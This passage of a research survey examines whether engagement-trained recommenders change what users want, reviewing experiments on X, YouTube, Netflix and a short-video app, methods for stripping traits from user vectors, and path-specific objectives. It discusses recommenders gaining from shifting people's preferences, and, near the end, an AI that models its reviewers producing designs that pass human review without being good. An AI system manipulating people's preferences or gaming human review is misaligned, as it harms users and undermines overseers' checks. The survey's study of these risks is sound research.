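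It is also unclear whether X gained anything from the change in opinion. Turning on the ranked feed raised an engagement index by 0.14 standard deviations, but that feed also had more entertainment and posts with several times as many likes, so people had other reasons to engage. To show that X gained from the shift itself, researchers would have to put everyone back on the same feed and check whether the people who had become more conservative used it more.

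### Hostile posts and filter bubbles

Switching people from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how often people saw hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, and classified the post as hostile if it had at least four.

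*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in its final version in *Science* in 2025, reports two ten-day experiments run in the summer of 2024. In total, 1,256 people completed them, and their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, a browser extension then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half of the participants, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the experiments ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other political party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control group, participants who saw less hostile content were 2.1 points warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Both estimates have wide margins of error that come close to zero.

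In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw less hostile content also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100. The final survey showed no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues take this to mean that the effects on mood were short-lived, although participants answered a different question in the final survey, about how often they had felt each emotion.

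The result is compatible with the finding that X's own ranking left hostility between parties unchanged. The extension changed exposure to hostile posts much more than switching between X's ranked and chronological feeds is likely to, and it was tested in an election year. Together, the two experiments suggest that a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents, but that X's ranking in 2023 had little such effect compared with a chronological feed.

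Piccardi and colleagues also did not find that hostility increased engagement. Time on X, likes, reposts and visits did not differ significantly between the groups. People engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. The repost rate rose from 0.52% to 1.07% with more hostile content, which was not a significant difference, but a larger study could still find a gain. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, by Stray, Baker and colleagues, also examines whether a platform can reduce polarisation without losing engagement.

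The best-known worry about video recommendations is that they lead people into "filter bubbles", where they see only one side, or down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme material. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, created both conditions in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Participants used a custom-built interface that offered real YouTube videos with manipulated recommendations, then answered questions about their views. The manipulated recommendations had limited effects on polarisation.

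This counts against the idea that a single evening of bad recommendations radicalises the average viewer, but it is weaker evidence about slow change. Participants in the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* watched for an average of 23 minutes, about half the time that participants in the hostile-posts experiment spent on X in one day. An effect too small to detect after 23 minutes could add up over a year or level off after the first hour, and the experiment was too short to show which.

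### Tastes in video and music

Political opinions are convenient to study because surveys of them already exist, but changing them does not particularly serve a recommender's objective. Changing people's appetite for gossip, games or short videos could serve it more directly. A null result about party politics would not rule out such changes.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as unscripted shows, films or titles in a particular language, in place of random titles from outside it. The experiment was designed to measure how recommendations steer people from one title to another. It provides evidence about exposure and choice rather than changes in taste, since someone may pick a documentary because it is at the top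 of the screen without being any more interested in documentaries than before.

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, measured taste directly. They recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't know much electronic music. After four weeks with no intervention, participants received a mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks, with highly varied mixes for one group and less varied mixes for the other. The researchers tested them again after another four weeks with no intervention. They measured how open people were to listening to the genre, on a scale from 0 to 5, and used a word-association test to detect positive or negative attitudes that people might not report.

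The share of people who scored at least 3 for openness rose from 73% to 86% in the high-variety group and from 76% to 82% in the other group. These percentages are based on very few people, with the number of low scorers in the high-variety group falling from 12 out of 45 to 6 out of 42. There was no group without music, so the rise could come from answering the same questionnaire six times or from the less interested people dropping out. The association scores drifted towards neutral, but extreme scores on a noisy test tend to do that anyway when people retake it.

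The difference in behaviour was clearer. People in the high-variety group liked their mixes slightly less but were more likely to open the playlist afterwards to see what they had heard. The study takes the right kind of measurement at the right time and could serve as a model for a larger one. But the researchers chose the music in advance, and no recommender learned from the listeners.

### The reminder to go to sleep

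In spring 2022, the company behind a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users recorded short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses what happened when the company promoted these videos. For about a week, the system added a bonus to the videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of the videos.

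The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 controls. In the group with the bonus, use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose 14.75% and total use rose 2.18%. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared.

Only 18% of the people in the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the controls. If the reminders caused the whole difference in night use between the groups, they increased it by 93% among the people who received one because of the campaign. That increase is relative to the average for all users, a third of whom never opened the app at night that week. Relative to the average for people who did, it is closer to 60%, which is still very large for one video of less than 30 seconds.

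Luo and colleagues argue that the system detected a preference people already had. In their account, it had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and because it rarely showed them any, it could not detect their interest. The reminder broke this loop. People responded to it, the system updated its estimates of their preferences, and their feeds improved.

To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

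videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

For eight weeks, the treated group's feeds contained relatively more games, anime, sports and celebrity entertainment. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain most. Treated users also played a larger share of what the system recommended in nearly every category. This increase did not depend on how closely a category was related to celebrities, so Luo and colleagues attribute it to better choices within each category rather than to the reminders acting as advertisements for celebrities.

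Discovery is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't fit the details very well. The share of games in people's feeds rose by 3.9% relative to its usual level, while celebrity entertainment, the kind of content the campaign promoted, rose by only 0.6%. A habit of staying up could produce the same pattern. The system uses the time of day as an input, so people who watch more at 3 a.m. will get more of whatever it recommends then, which may include a lot of games. Luo and colleagues reject habit because it should repeat people's old viewing patterns, but a habit of watching later could change those patterns because the feed changes with the hour. A better argument against habit is that people did not watch more live streams, which a general habit of late-night use should also have increased.

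A changed appetite for the app would fit the results as well, since people played more of nearly everything. The researchers had no survey or other measure from outside the app, so they can't rule it out. They did show that a tiny change to a live feed can raise engagement for weeks, and that the company running it may not expect this.

### How the experiments score

| Study | Random assignment | Wants measured outside the feed | Lasted after treatment | System gained from the change |
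|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Yes, of a displayed rating | Stated liking only | Not tested | Only in apparent accuracy |
| Guess and colleagues | Yes, of the feed | Attitudes; no change found | No change to track | No change to gain from |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Yes, of like-minded sources | Attitudes; no change found | No change to track | No change to gain from |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, outside the live site | Attitudes; limited change | Not tested | Not tested |
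| Piccardi and colleagues | Yes, of the researchers' reranking | Feelings about the other party; changed | Measured one day later | No significant gain |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes, of X's own ranking | Opinions and priorities; changed | Suggested for follows, not tested for opinions | Engagement rose, cause unclear |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | Yes, of boosted categories | No | Not tested | Not tested |
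| Porcaro and colleagues | Yes, of variety, with no untreated group | Openness to a genre; rose in both groups | Measured four weeks later | No live system |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes, of a small boost | No | Yes, for use of the app | Engagement rose, but no change in wants shown |

No row meets all four requirements. The experiment on X's own ranking comes closest to showing that what people want changed, and the result on sleep reminders comes closest to showing a lasting gain for the platform. The two can't be combined to make up for what each lacks, because they concern different platforms and different kinds of change.

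### The missing link to the user vector

None of these experiments connects a shift to what the recommender had learned about the person who shifted. Luo and colleagues came closest, since their explanation depends on errors in the app's user vectors. If they are right, the effect should be largest for the people whose vectors were most wrong about celebrity content. But they could not observe those errors directly, even though the company had run the experiment and shared its logs.

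They used the share of celebrity videos in each person's earlier feed as a substitute and divided people into five groups, from the highest share to the lowest. The boost to celebrity content was about zero in the top group, 1.1% in the second, 1.7% in the third, and 0.6% in the two lowest groups. This matches their prediction that the system would learn most about people in the middle, but none of the differences from the top group was statistically significant.

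To test directly whether a latent user model helps change what people want, a company would save every participant's user vector before the experiment. It would then rank feeds for one random group using their own vectors, and for another using less precise versions, such as the average vector of people with similar tastes. If wants changed more in the first group, and that change later increased engagement, the latent user model would have contributed to the change. The company could also use the saved vectors to check whether the ranking had put the most pressure on the people whose wants were easiest to change.

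Outside researchers could design this test and analyse the results, but they couldn't run it on a live platform alone. A browser extension can reorder the posts that a platform has already sent, but it can't access the vectors or the posts that were ranked too low to be sent. To show people more hostile content, Piccardi and colleagues had to borrow posts from other participants' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues relied on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and their sample was too small to compare effects reliably between Democrats and Republicans, let alone between regions of a vector space. A platform can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

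The company would also need to train a separate copy of the model for each group. Users normally share one set of weights, so what the system learns from the treated group can change the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues point out that this would make the measured difference smaller than the true effect.

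## Can the traits, or the incentive, be taken out?

A company could act without waiting for such experiments. It could remove traits from its user vectors, so that the ranking system has less information about whom to influence. Or it could keep the vectors and change the training objective, so that the system isn't rewarded for changing people. Researchers have tried both, mostly on public datasets and in simulations.

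### Training against a probe

The usual way to remove a trait is adversarial training, in which a probe and a recommender train together with opposed goals. Resheff and colleagues attached probes for gender and age to the user vectors of their MovieLens recommender. At each step, a probe reads a person's vector and guesses the trait, and its weights change so that it will guess better next time. The person's vector changes too, in a direction that improves the film predictions and makes the probe's guess worse:

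new u = u − step size × (gradient of the recommendation loss − λ × gradient of the probe's loss)

A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training normally subtracts it. The minus sign before λ means the probe's gradient is added instead, which pushes the probe's loss up. Setting λ to zero restores the ordinary recommender.

Suppose a woman has the vector (0.5, 0.8), and the probe estimates the chance that someone is a woman by applying the sigmoid to the second number. It gives her 69%. With a step size of 0.5 and λ at 1, the reversed gradient lowers her second number by 0.5 × 0.31, to about 0.65, and the estimate drops to 66%. If the second number also helps predict what she watches, the recommendation loss pushes it back up, and λ sets how strongly the reversed gradient counters that push.

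With 10 numbers per vector and λ at 0.1, the probe's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 71.3% for gender and from 41.3% to 34.3% for age, which is about as accurate as always guessing the largest group. The share of people whose hidden film made the top ten fell from 3.05% to 2.88%, a difference of about 10 people out of 6,040, which could easily be chance. With 20 numbers per vector, though, the same λ cut the share by about a third, from 3.00% to 2.04%.

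Resheff and colleagues also tried other classifiers on the cleaned vectors, including support vector machines and random forests, and none beat guessing by more than a tenth of a point. But they ran this check with λ at 1, where the hidden-film score was 2.43%, a fifth lower than without the defence, and not on the version that reduced the score less.

Accuracy is also a weak test of removal, because a probe can score no better than the majority-class rate while the vectors still contain information about gender. For example, if the vectors sorted people into one group that was 60% male and another that was 80% male, the probe's best guess for everyone would be "man".

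Adversarial training can even make traits easier to predict from the vectors. With 50 numbers per vector and λ at 1, the gender probe reached 86% and the age probe 70%, compared with 78% and 45% for the undefended vectors. Resheff and colleagues suspect that training had become unstable. In tests by Feng and colleagues, adversarial training on a music dataset raised an attacker's score for gender from 72% to 98%. This could happen, for example, if training overshoots and pushes women's vectors to the men's side of the probe's boundary and men's to the women's side. A fresh probe would then only have to learn that the sides had swapped.

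### Making the groups match

RAID, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, is designed to give every group the same distribution of vectors rather than to train against a particular probe. If men's and women's vectors had exactly the same distribution, no classifier, however powerful, could use them to tell the groups apart.

If each person's vector were a single number, three men might be at 1, 2 and 3 and three women at 3, 4 and 5. Adding 1 to each man's number and subtracting 1 from each woman's puts both groups at 2, 3 and 4, which removes the difference between the groups but keeps the differences within them. RAID does this in many dimensions. It first trains the recommender normally, then calculates a target distribution as close as possible to all the groups and pulls each group towards it as training continues. The target is closer to the larger groups, so fewer people's vectors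 have to move far, and a further term keeps the vectors from being squeezed together.

The table shows average results across four datasets and three types of recommender. Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's accuracy on each group, so guessing gives 50% for a trait with two values. For gender on MovieLens 1M, a perfect defence would lower balanced accuracy by about a third, from 75% to 50%.

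| Defence | Fall in attacker's balanced accuracy | Fall in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the vectors | 19% | 59% |
| Adversarial training | 13% | 15% |
| An earlier method applied after training | 22% | 9% |
| RAID | 29% | 6% |

RAID lowered the attacker's gender score on MovieLens 1M to 50% for all three recommenders. It was less successful on the largest dataset, from the music site Last.fm, where the attacker's score against one recommender fell only from 73% to 64%.

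Feng and colleagues count a lower attacker score as a better defence, which is wrong below 50%. One of their attackers, a support vector machine, scored 41% for gender, and reversing its guesses would give 59%. The low score could be an artefact of the test, because RAID matches the groups across all the users whose gender it has. Any small difference left among the users who train the attacker must then be offset by an opposite difference among the rest. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how well the defence would protect people who weren't part of the matching.

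### Unlearning several traits

In some places, people have a legal right to have their data deleted, and engineers can retrain a recommender without it. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this doesn't help with a trait the system inferred, because the trait was never in the data. Attribute unlearning instead edits the vectors, often after training has finished. If traits are removed one after another, removing the second can bring back the first.

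LEGO makes a separate copy of the user vectors for each trait. In the first copy it removes as much information about gender as it can without moving any vector too far, in the second it does the same for age, and so on. It then blends the copies, choosing the proportions that leave the least information about all the traits. On average, the attacker's balanced accuracy fell by 24% and ranking quality by 3.4%.

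Blending copies of a vector that each have one trait removed can leave both traits detectable. Suppose a vector has one number for gender and one for age, both equal to 1. The copy without gender is (0, 1), the copy without age is (1, 0), and an equal blend is (0.5, 0.5). Both traits remain at half strength, and a probe can compensate by doubling its weights. Other variation in real vectors would help hide the weakened traits, but the results suggest that some of the problem remains. When Yu and colleagues removed gender and age together from one MovieLens 1M recommender, the attacker's score fell from 72% to 56%, while guessing would score at most 50%.

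### Why removal is fragile

To use any of these methods, someone has to choose a trait in advance, such as gender or age, and supply labels for a large number of users. A company would therefore have to collect data on sexual orientation to stop its vectors from revealing it. Removing every trait at once would not solve this problem because, as Resheff and colleagues note, a vector with no information about anything related to people's choices would be useless for recommending.

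A defence that works against current probes may also fail against later ones. Resheff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee removal. They cite work on text by Elazar and Goldberg, in which a similar method defeated the probe used in training, but a different classifier could still recover the demographics.

Traits are also hard to remove because they correlate with tastes. If women in a dataset watch more romances, a vector that accurately records a liking for romances also reveals something about gender. A defence can remove that signal completely only by making men and women look equally keen on romances, which makes recommendations worse for both. Edits to stored vectors also won't last if the system recomputes the vectors from people's recent actions, as SASRec does. The company would have to change the shared weights, and ordinary retraining on clicks would then reward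 the system for learning the trait again.

### Deleting a named direction

An engineer could make a more targeted change by using a sparse autoencoder to look for the direction that represents a trait, then switching that direction off. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) reports that many directions in one type of recommender match recognisable concepts, even though training used no descriptions of the items, and that changing them steers the recommendations.

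The most careful test concerns item popularity. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained an autoencoder on SASRec's user vectors. They invented some users who had watched only popular films and others who had watched only obscure ones, and measured how differently each of the autoencoder's 4,096 directions responded to the two groups. They then turned down the directions associated with popular films and turned up those associated with obscure ones.

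The control added random noise to the same number of directions. The test of women's clothing directions on Amazon data had no such comparison. The outcome measured was how unevenly the recommender spread its recommendations over the catalogue, on a scale where 0 means every film appears equally often. Adjusting all 4,096 directions lowered this from 0.749 to 0.668, while noise lowered it only to 0.739, and both reduced ranking accuracy by about 5%. The directions therefore affect the ranking in the way their labels suggest.

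But adjusting only the 1,024 directions most strongly tied to popularity barely helped. The score fell to 0.747, a smaller improvement than noise produced, though with less damage to accuracy. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026), which also deals with popularity, describes such directions as largely independent, so that engineers can change one with little effect on the others. Even if they are independent, a single trait can be spread over thousands of directions.

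Age and gender are likely to be spread out too. The search of named MovieLens directions was only slightly better than chance at finding demographic groups, so an engineer looking for an "over 56" direction to delete might not find one. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, and part of a trait could remain in what it misses. No one seems to have published results from deleting a personal trait this way and then training a new probe on what was left.

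### What a small cost implies

Papers on removing traits present a small loss of accuracy as a good result. A small loss can mean that the recommendations didn't depend on the trait, but it can also mean that the recommender still encodes the trait in a form the probe didn't detect.

Feng and colleagues' results include likely examples of both. On Last.fm, RAID lowered the attacker's gender score to about 50% for two recommenders while reducing ranking quality by at most 2%, so those systems apparently relied little on gender. The third recommender lost no ranking quality, but this was partly because RAID removed so little information about gender that the attacker still scored 64%. On MovieLens 1M, where the defence succeeded completely by this measure, it reduced ranking quality by 12–13%.

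To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could compare the recommendations before and after removing gender. If men's and women's lists differ as much as before, the system is still acting on gender or a proxy for it.

An average loss of accuracy can also hide larger losses for some people. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, studied differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's records can affect the model. In two of the four recommenders they tested, accuracy fell especially sharply for people with niche tastes. Removing a trait could have a similar effect on people whose tastes are unusual for their group, though the papers on removal report only averages.

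A loss of 3% or 6% is small only by academic standards. Meta's engineers consider a 0.02% improvement in prediction loss enough to affect revenue. The measures aren't directly comparable, but ad companies are unlikely to consider the loss from this defence negligible.

### Giving no credit for a changed person

The other approach leaves the traits in place and changes the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the observation that nobody can write down which preferences a person ought to have. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and they propose that a system should get no credit for reward that arrives through it:

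ordinary objective = reward from these recommendations, given the preferences they produce

path-specific objective = reward from these recommendations, given the preferences a default feed would have produced

In the ten-round example, a system with the ordinary objective shows susceptible people the provocative item, because it yields 6.9 clicks and the neutral item yields 5.0. If the system instead calculates clicks with their preferences fixed at the starting point, the provocative item yields only 3.0, so the system shows the neutral one.

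The safe-baseline penalties of Carroll and colleagues count against a system when people's preferences change, whereas a path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalizes the change. If a person's friends have already given them a taste for provocative items, the system will take that taste as given and strengthen it by showing them more, although it gets no credit for doing so. It would also have no incentive to help people develop new tastes, such as a taste for opera.

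Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, where seeing a topic always increases interest in it. They changed the score that decides which learners get copied to use the preferences people would have had anyway. Interests still drifted, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, looked effective at first but ended with more drift than doing nothing.

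So the method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that they rarely change for the worse without a deliberate effort to change them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views might be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. They also say that stability fails if the content a person finds most interesting would also radicalise them, because a system designed only to interest them will then radicalise them as a side effect.

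Computing the objective takes a lot of knowledge. The company has to decide which facts about a person are delicate, which is a moral choice. In the simulation, for example, changing people's interests was off limits, but winning their loyalty with good recommendations was allowed. The company also has to estimate people's current preferences, which clicks show only indirectly, choose a default feed, and work out how preferences would develop under it.

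No experiment can provide the answer for effects that take more than one step, because it would need people who have seen the provocative feed but have the preferences of people who saw the default one. An A/B test can only produce people who saw one feed or the other. The company therefore has to rely on a simulation, and existing simulations differ on how preferences change. Freezing preferences at their starting values avoids having to predict them, but it is a reasonable approximation only if they would have changed little anyway.

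### Asking people instead of counting clicks

Surveys are much easier to use, and platforms already run them. The argument for them is that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want on reflection. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured this gap on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets from the user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political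 tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations.

The researchers then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by these answers. The new top ten contained less anger and less hostility between parties than Twitter's ranking did. Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. There may have been few civil posts from political opponents to promote, since there were only 20 tweets to choose from and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. By contrast, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that exposure to opposing views stayed at a similar level when young adults arranged news feeds themselves. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than a random ordering did.

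Turning what people say they want into a ranking can go wrong. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds built from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants approved the preferences the interviews elicited but did not prefer the resulting feeds to a simpler baseline, partly because long lists of minor wishes drowned out the important ones. Morewedge and colleagues warn against entirely replacing behavioural data with stated preferences, since people often can't explain their own preferences, and recommend combining the two.

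Facebook mixes survey answers into its ranking of Reels. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks some viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict everyone else's answers, and the ranking promotes videos with high predicted scores and demotes those with low ones. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

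People evidently got videos they rated more highly, which is an improvement, but the change does little to remove the incentive. The survey score is one input alongside predicted engagement, and the small model that produces it relies partly on the main model's engagement predictions, so both inputs draw on the same latent user model. Meta also judged the change by whether people came back.

Another survey at Meta, described in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just watched. The researchers designed this question to capture future behaviour, and the answers predicted next-day return better than clicks or a question about whether a video was worth the viewer's time. Using predicted answers in the ranking raised both engagement and retention in a 14-day test. Such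 a survey has the form of a stated preference, but its answers stand for later engagement, so training a one-step predictor on them brings back some of the incentive that one-step training leaves out.

Even when a survey question asks purely about satisfaction, a person whose preferences have changed will answer from the new ones. In the ten-round example, a susceptible person who has come to like provocative videos could honestly say that they match their interests "a great deal". A system that maximised the sum of survey scores over months would therefore still score higher by making people easier to please. Stated ratings also move for lesser reasons. Adomavicius and colleagues shifted them just by displaying an invented prediction.

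Surveys are a better remedy for the harm Gorman and Armstrong describe, in which a recommender gets views with tricks that people don't value. Someone who finished a video only because of a cliffhanger can say that it wasn't worth the time. To address preference shift, the company would have to judge later recommendations by answers people gave before the system could influence them, much as a path-specific objective with frozen preferences does.

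### Is one enough without the other?

In the ten-round example, removing information about susceptibility narrowly removes the incentive. If 60% of people were susceptible instead of half, the system would show everyone the provocative item. The other 40%, whom a better-informed system would have left alone, would then get ten provocative items they mostly don't want. Removing a trait can therefore either prevent manipulation or spread it to more people.

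A defence would also have to remove susceptibility itself, but the published ones target age, gender and occupation, and there are no ready labels for susceptibility. It is hard to separate from the task, since a system that predicts whether someone will click on a fourth provocative video has to learn how people responded after the first three. Even if it were removed, a long-horizon system could rediscover it by trial and error.

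Removing the incentive does more to reduce preference shift than removing the traits, because training then doesn't reward the system for using people's traits to change their preferences. But the traits can still cause harm. An attacker who obtains the vectors can read the traits from them, and an ad ranker can still steer job ads by gender. Predicting only the next click is also enough to show scam ads to the people most likely to click on them.

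## Do these systems model humans, and is that a side effect?

Whether these systems model humans as a side effect also matters to some AI safety researchers. In the 2019 article *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, argued that the field should put more effort into advanced AI that works without modelling humans. If a recommender learns a model of humans just from predicting clicks, giving an AI a narrow task may not be enough to keep such models out of it.

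### The argument for leaving humans out

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" broadly, to cover any model that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as approval, stated preferences or observed behaviour, as well as models of other aspects of human thinking and behaviour. Their example is a model that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A click predictor is nearly the same, except that it predicts people's responses to posts. By this definition, every recommender trained on clicks contains a human model, but the definition doesn't tell us how much of a person that model captures.

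They worry that human models make human checks less independent. They imagine an AI designing a city's transit system and people reviewing the result. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible designs are good and that all 20 look good to the reviewers, but so do 10 of the 80 bad ones. If one AI mostly has information about transit, 70% of its designs might be good, with the rest spread evenly over the bad ones. About 74% of its designs would pass review, and 95% of those would be good. If another AI has information only about what reviewers like, it might choose evenly among the 30 designs that look good. All of its designs would pass, but only 67% would be good. Before review, the two AIs produce about the same share of good designs, but review improves only the first one's results.

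Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation, because an AI with a good psychological model of people could use it to predict their mistakes. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building a system that models people might produce one that manipulates them.

They concede that human models may be hard to avoid. The designer of a transit system needs some information about the people who will use it, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever wrote them. They call these implicit human models.

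In a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that a system which models people is closer to manipulating them, but proposed treating human modelling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10. Shah thought a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task and much less on whether people supply the training feedback. Shah used made-up figures to illustrate this. Human feedback on how it reasons might increase a physics system's information about humans tenfold, but a sales or marketing system's by only 1%, because its task already requires so much. Shah was also more optimistic than Garrabrant about overseeing systems that model people, and thought that avoiding human models was unlikely to work.

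An ad ranker does sales and marketing, so it should be high on Shah's scale. But how high depends on what we count as modelling a human.

### Five tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that part of a neural network represents a property. The network's activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding wrote the criteria for language models, but they also make sense for user vectors. The last two tests in the table require more than representing a property, since a system could represent someone's age and still have very little in common with a model of a human being.

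| Test | Result for recommenders |
|---|---|
| The vector carries information about the person | Met for tastes, and more weakly for age and gender |
| The system uses that information | Met for tastes, suggestive evidence for age and gender |
| The vector can be wrong about the person | Probably met for tastes, open for age and gender |
| The system predicts responses to situations unlike its training data | Partly met for new people and new sequences of items, otherwise open |
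| The system represents beliefs and desires | Desires only in the form of tastes, no evidence of beliefs |

### Information

Harding measures information by how much the vector reduces uncertainty about the trait:

information = uncertainty about the trait − uncertainty that remains given the vector

A probe's average loss can't be smaller than the second term, so a probe gives a lower bound on the information. In MovieLens 1M, where 71.7% of users are men, the uncertainty about a random user's gender is 0.86 bits. If a probe's average loss were 0.75 bits, the vectors would contain at least 0.11 bits of information about gender. They might contain more in a form the probe couldn't extract, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

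User vectors pass this test, but so do many things that nobody would call models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the traditional examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which do the same for temperature. A shopping basket full of nappies carries information about parenthood before any recommender processes it.

Burr and Cristianini (2019) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can Machines Read our Minds?*, but their definitions require little more than this first test. They use "mind" to mean the traits and states that psychological tests or medical diagnoses measure, and "read" to mean inferring something about these, with some probability, from a person's behaviour. They explicitly exclude the content of people's thoughts.

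In a review of 26 studies, the results vary a lot with who is being studied. One classifier used hashtags to identify Twitter users' political side, and was right for 91% of politicians and 84% of politically active users, but only 68% of less active users. Another detected depression from the Twitter activity of 476 people with about 70% accuracy. In both cases the researchers trained the classifier on the trait itself, so the studies don't show that a system trained on engagement would pick it up.

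### Use

To show that a system uses information about a trait, Harding would remove that information from the activations and check whether the output gets worse. The removal has to block every plausible way for later layers to read the trait, and it has to leave other information intact. The output also has to get worse in a way the trait would explain.

Tastes pass easily, because a recommender computes its ranking from them and predicts much better than a popularity ranking that ignores the person.

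The evidence for traits is harder to interpret. Removing gender from MovieLens vectors with RAID made the rankings worse, but the method may also have removed tastes that differ between men and women, and Harding's condition rules that out. The Amazon fashion experiment has a similar problem, because the system may have been using a taste rather than a trait. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the six directions they adjusted encode preferences for particular kinds of women's clothing rather than a global gender label.

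A trait can also be predictable from a recommender's user vectors without affecting what people see. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, trained recommenders on MovieLens 1M with defences against demographic probes. One defence added films to a person's history and removed others to hide the trait. They tried to predict gender and age from the vectors and, separately, from each person's top 40 recommended films, using people who weren't in the training data. With strong enough defences, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance, for the recommended films but was still about 0.6 for the vectors.

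A better classifier might have found a remaining signal in the films, and the rankings could differ further down. Even so, Vassøy and colleagues treat a probe's score as, at best, an upper limit on how much a trait can influence the recommendations.

Their ordinary recommender, which had no defence, behaved differently. They tested it on artificial datasets that varied in how much the tastes of two groups overlapped. The easier it was to tell the groups apart using the vectors, the easier it was using the recommendations, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear. So an undefended system seems to pass on most of the group differences it encodes, although it could do this by responding to tastes alone.

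Recommendations can differ between groups even when there is no user vector. Vassøy and colleagues also tested a rule that recommends to each person the most popular items they haven't already chosen. In some of the artificial datasets, the rule more often recommended one group's preferred items to the other group, because many people in the first group had already chosen them. Someone who saw only the recommendations could therefore infer group membership, even though the rule has no representation of the person.

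### Can the vector be wrong about someone?

A vector with no information about age doesn't misrepresent anyone's age. For Harding, a model misrepresents an input when its later layers process that input as if it had a property it lacks. The test is to shift the activations towards representing the input correctly, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output improves.

For the 50-year-old who watches what 16-year-olds watch, a probe would wrongly give an age of about 16. But moving the vector towards that of a typical 50-year-old would make the click predictions worse, so by Harding's test the vector doesn't misrepresent the person's age. It correctly represents a taste that usually goes with being young, and the mistake is in reading that taste as an age.

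The result is different if a parent lends a tablet to a child for a week. The recommender might then predict a 20% chance that the parent will click on a cartoon, when the true chance is 2%. Restoring the old vector would improve the predictions, so the new one was wrong about the parent's tastes. The experiment with celebrity sleep reminders may be a real example, if Luo and colleagues are right that the app had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity videos.

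To show that a vector represents age as well as tastes, researchers would have to find people whose age the probe gets wrong, correct the age in their vectors without changing the recorded tastes, and find that the predictions improve. The MovieLens probing experiments didn't try this. It might not be possible, because a vector may have no separate component for age.

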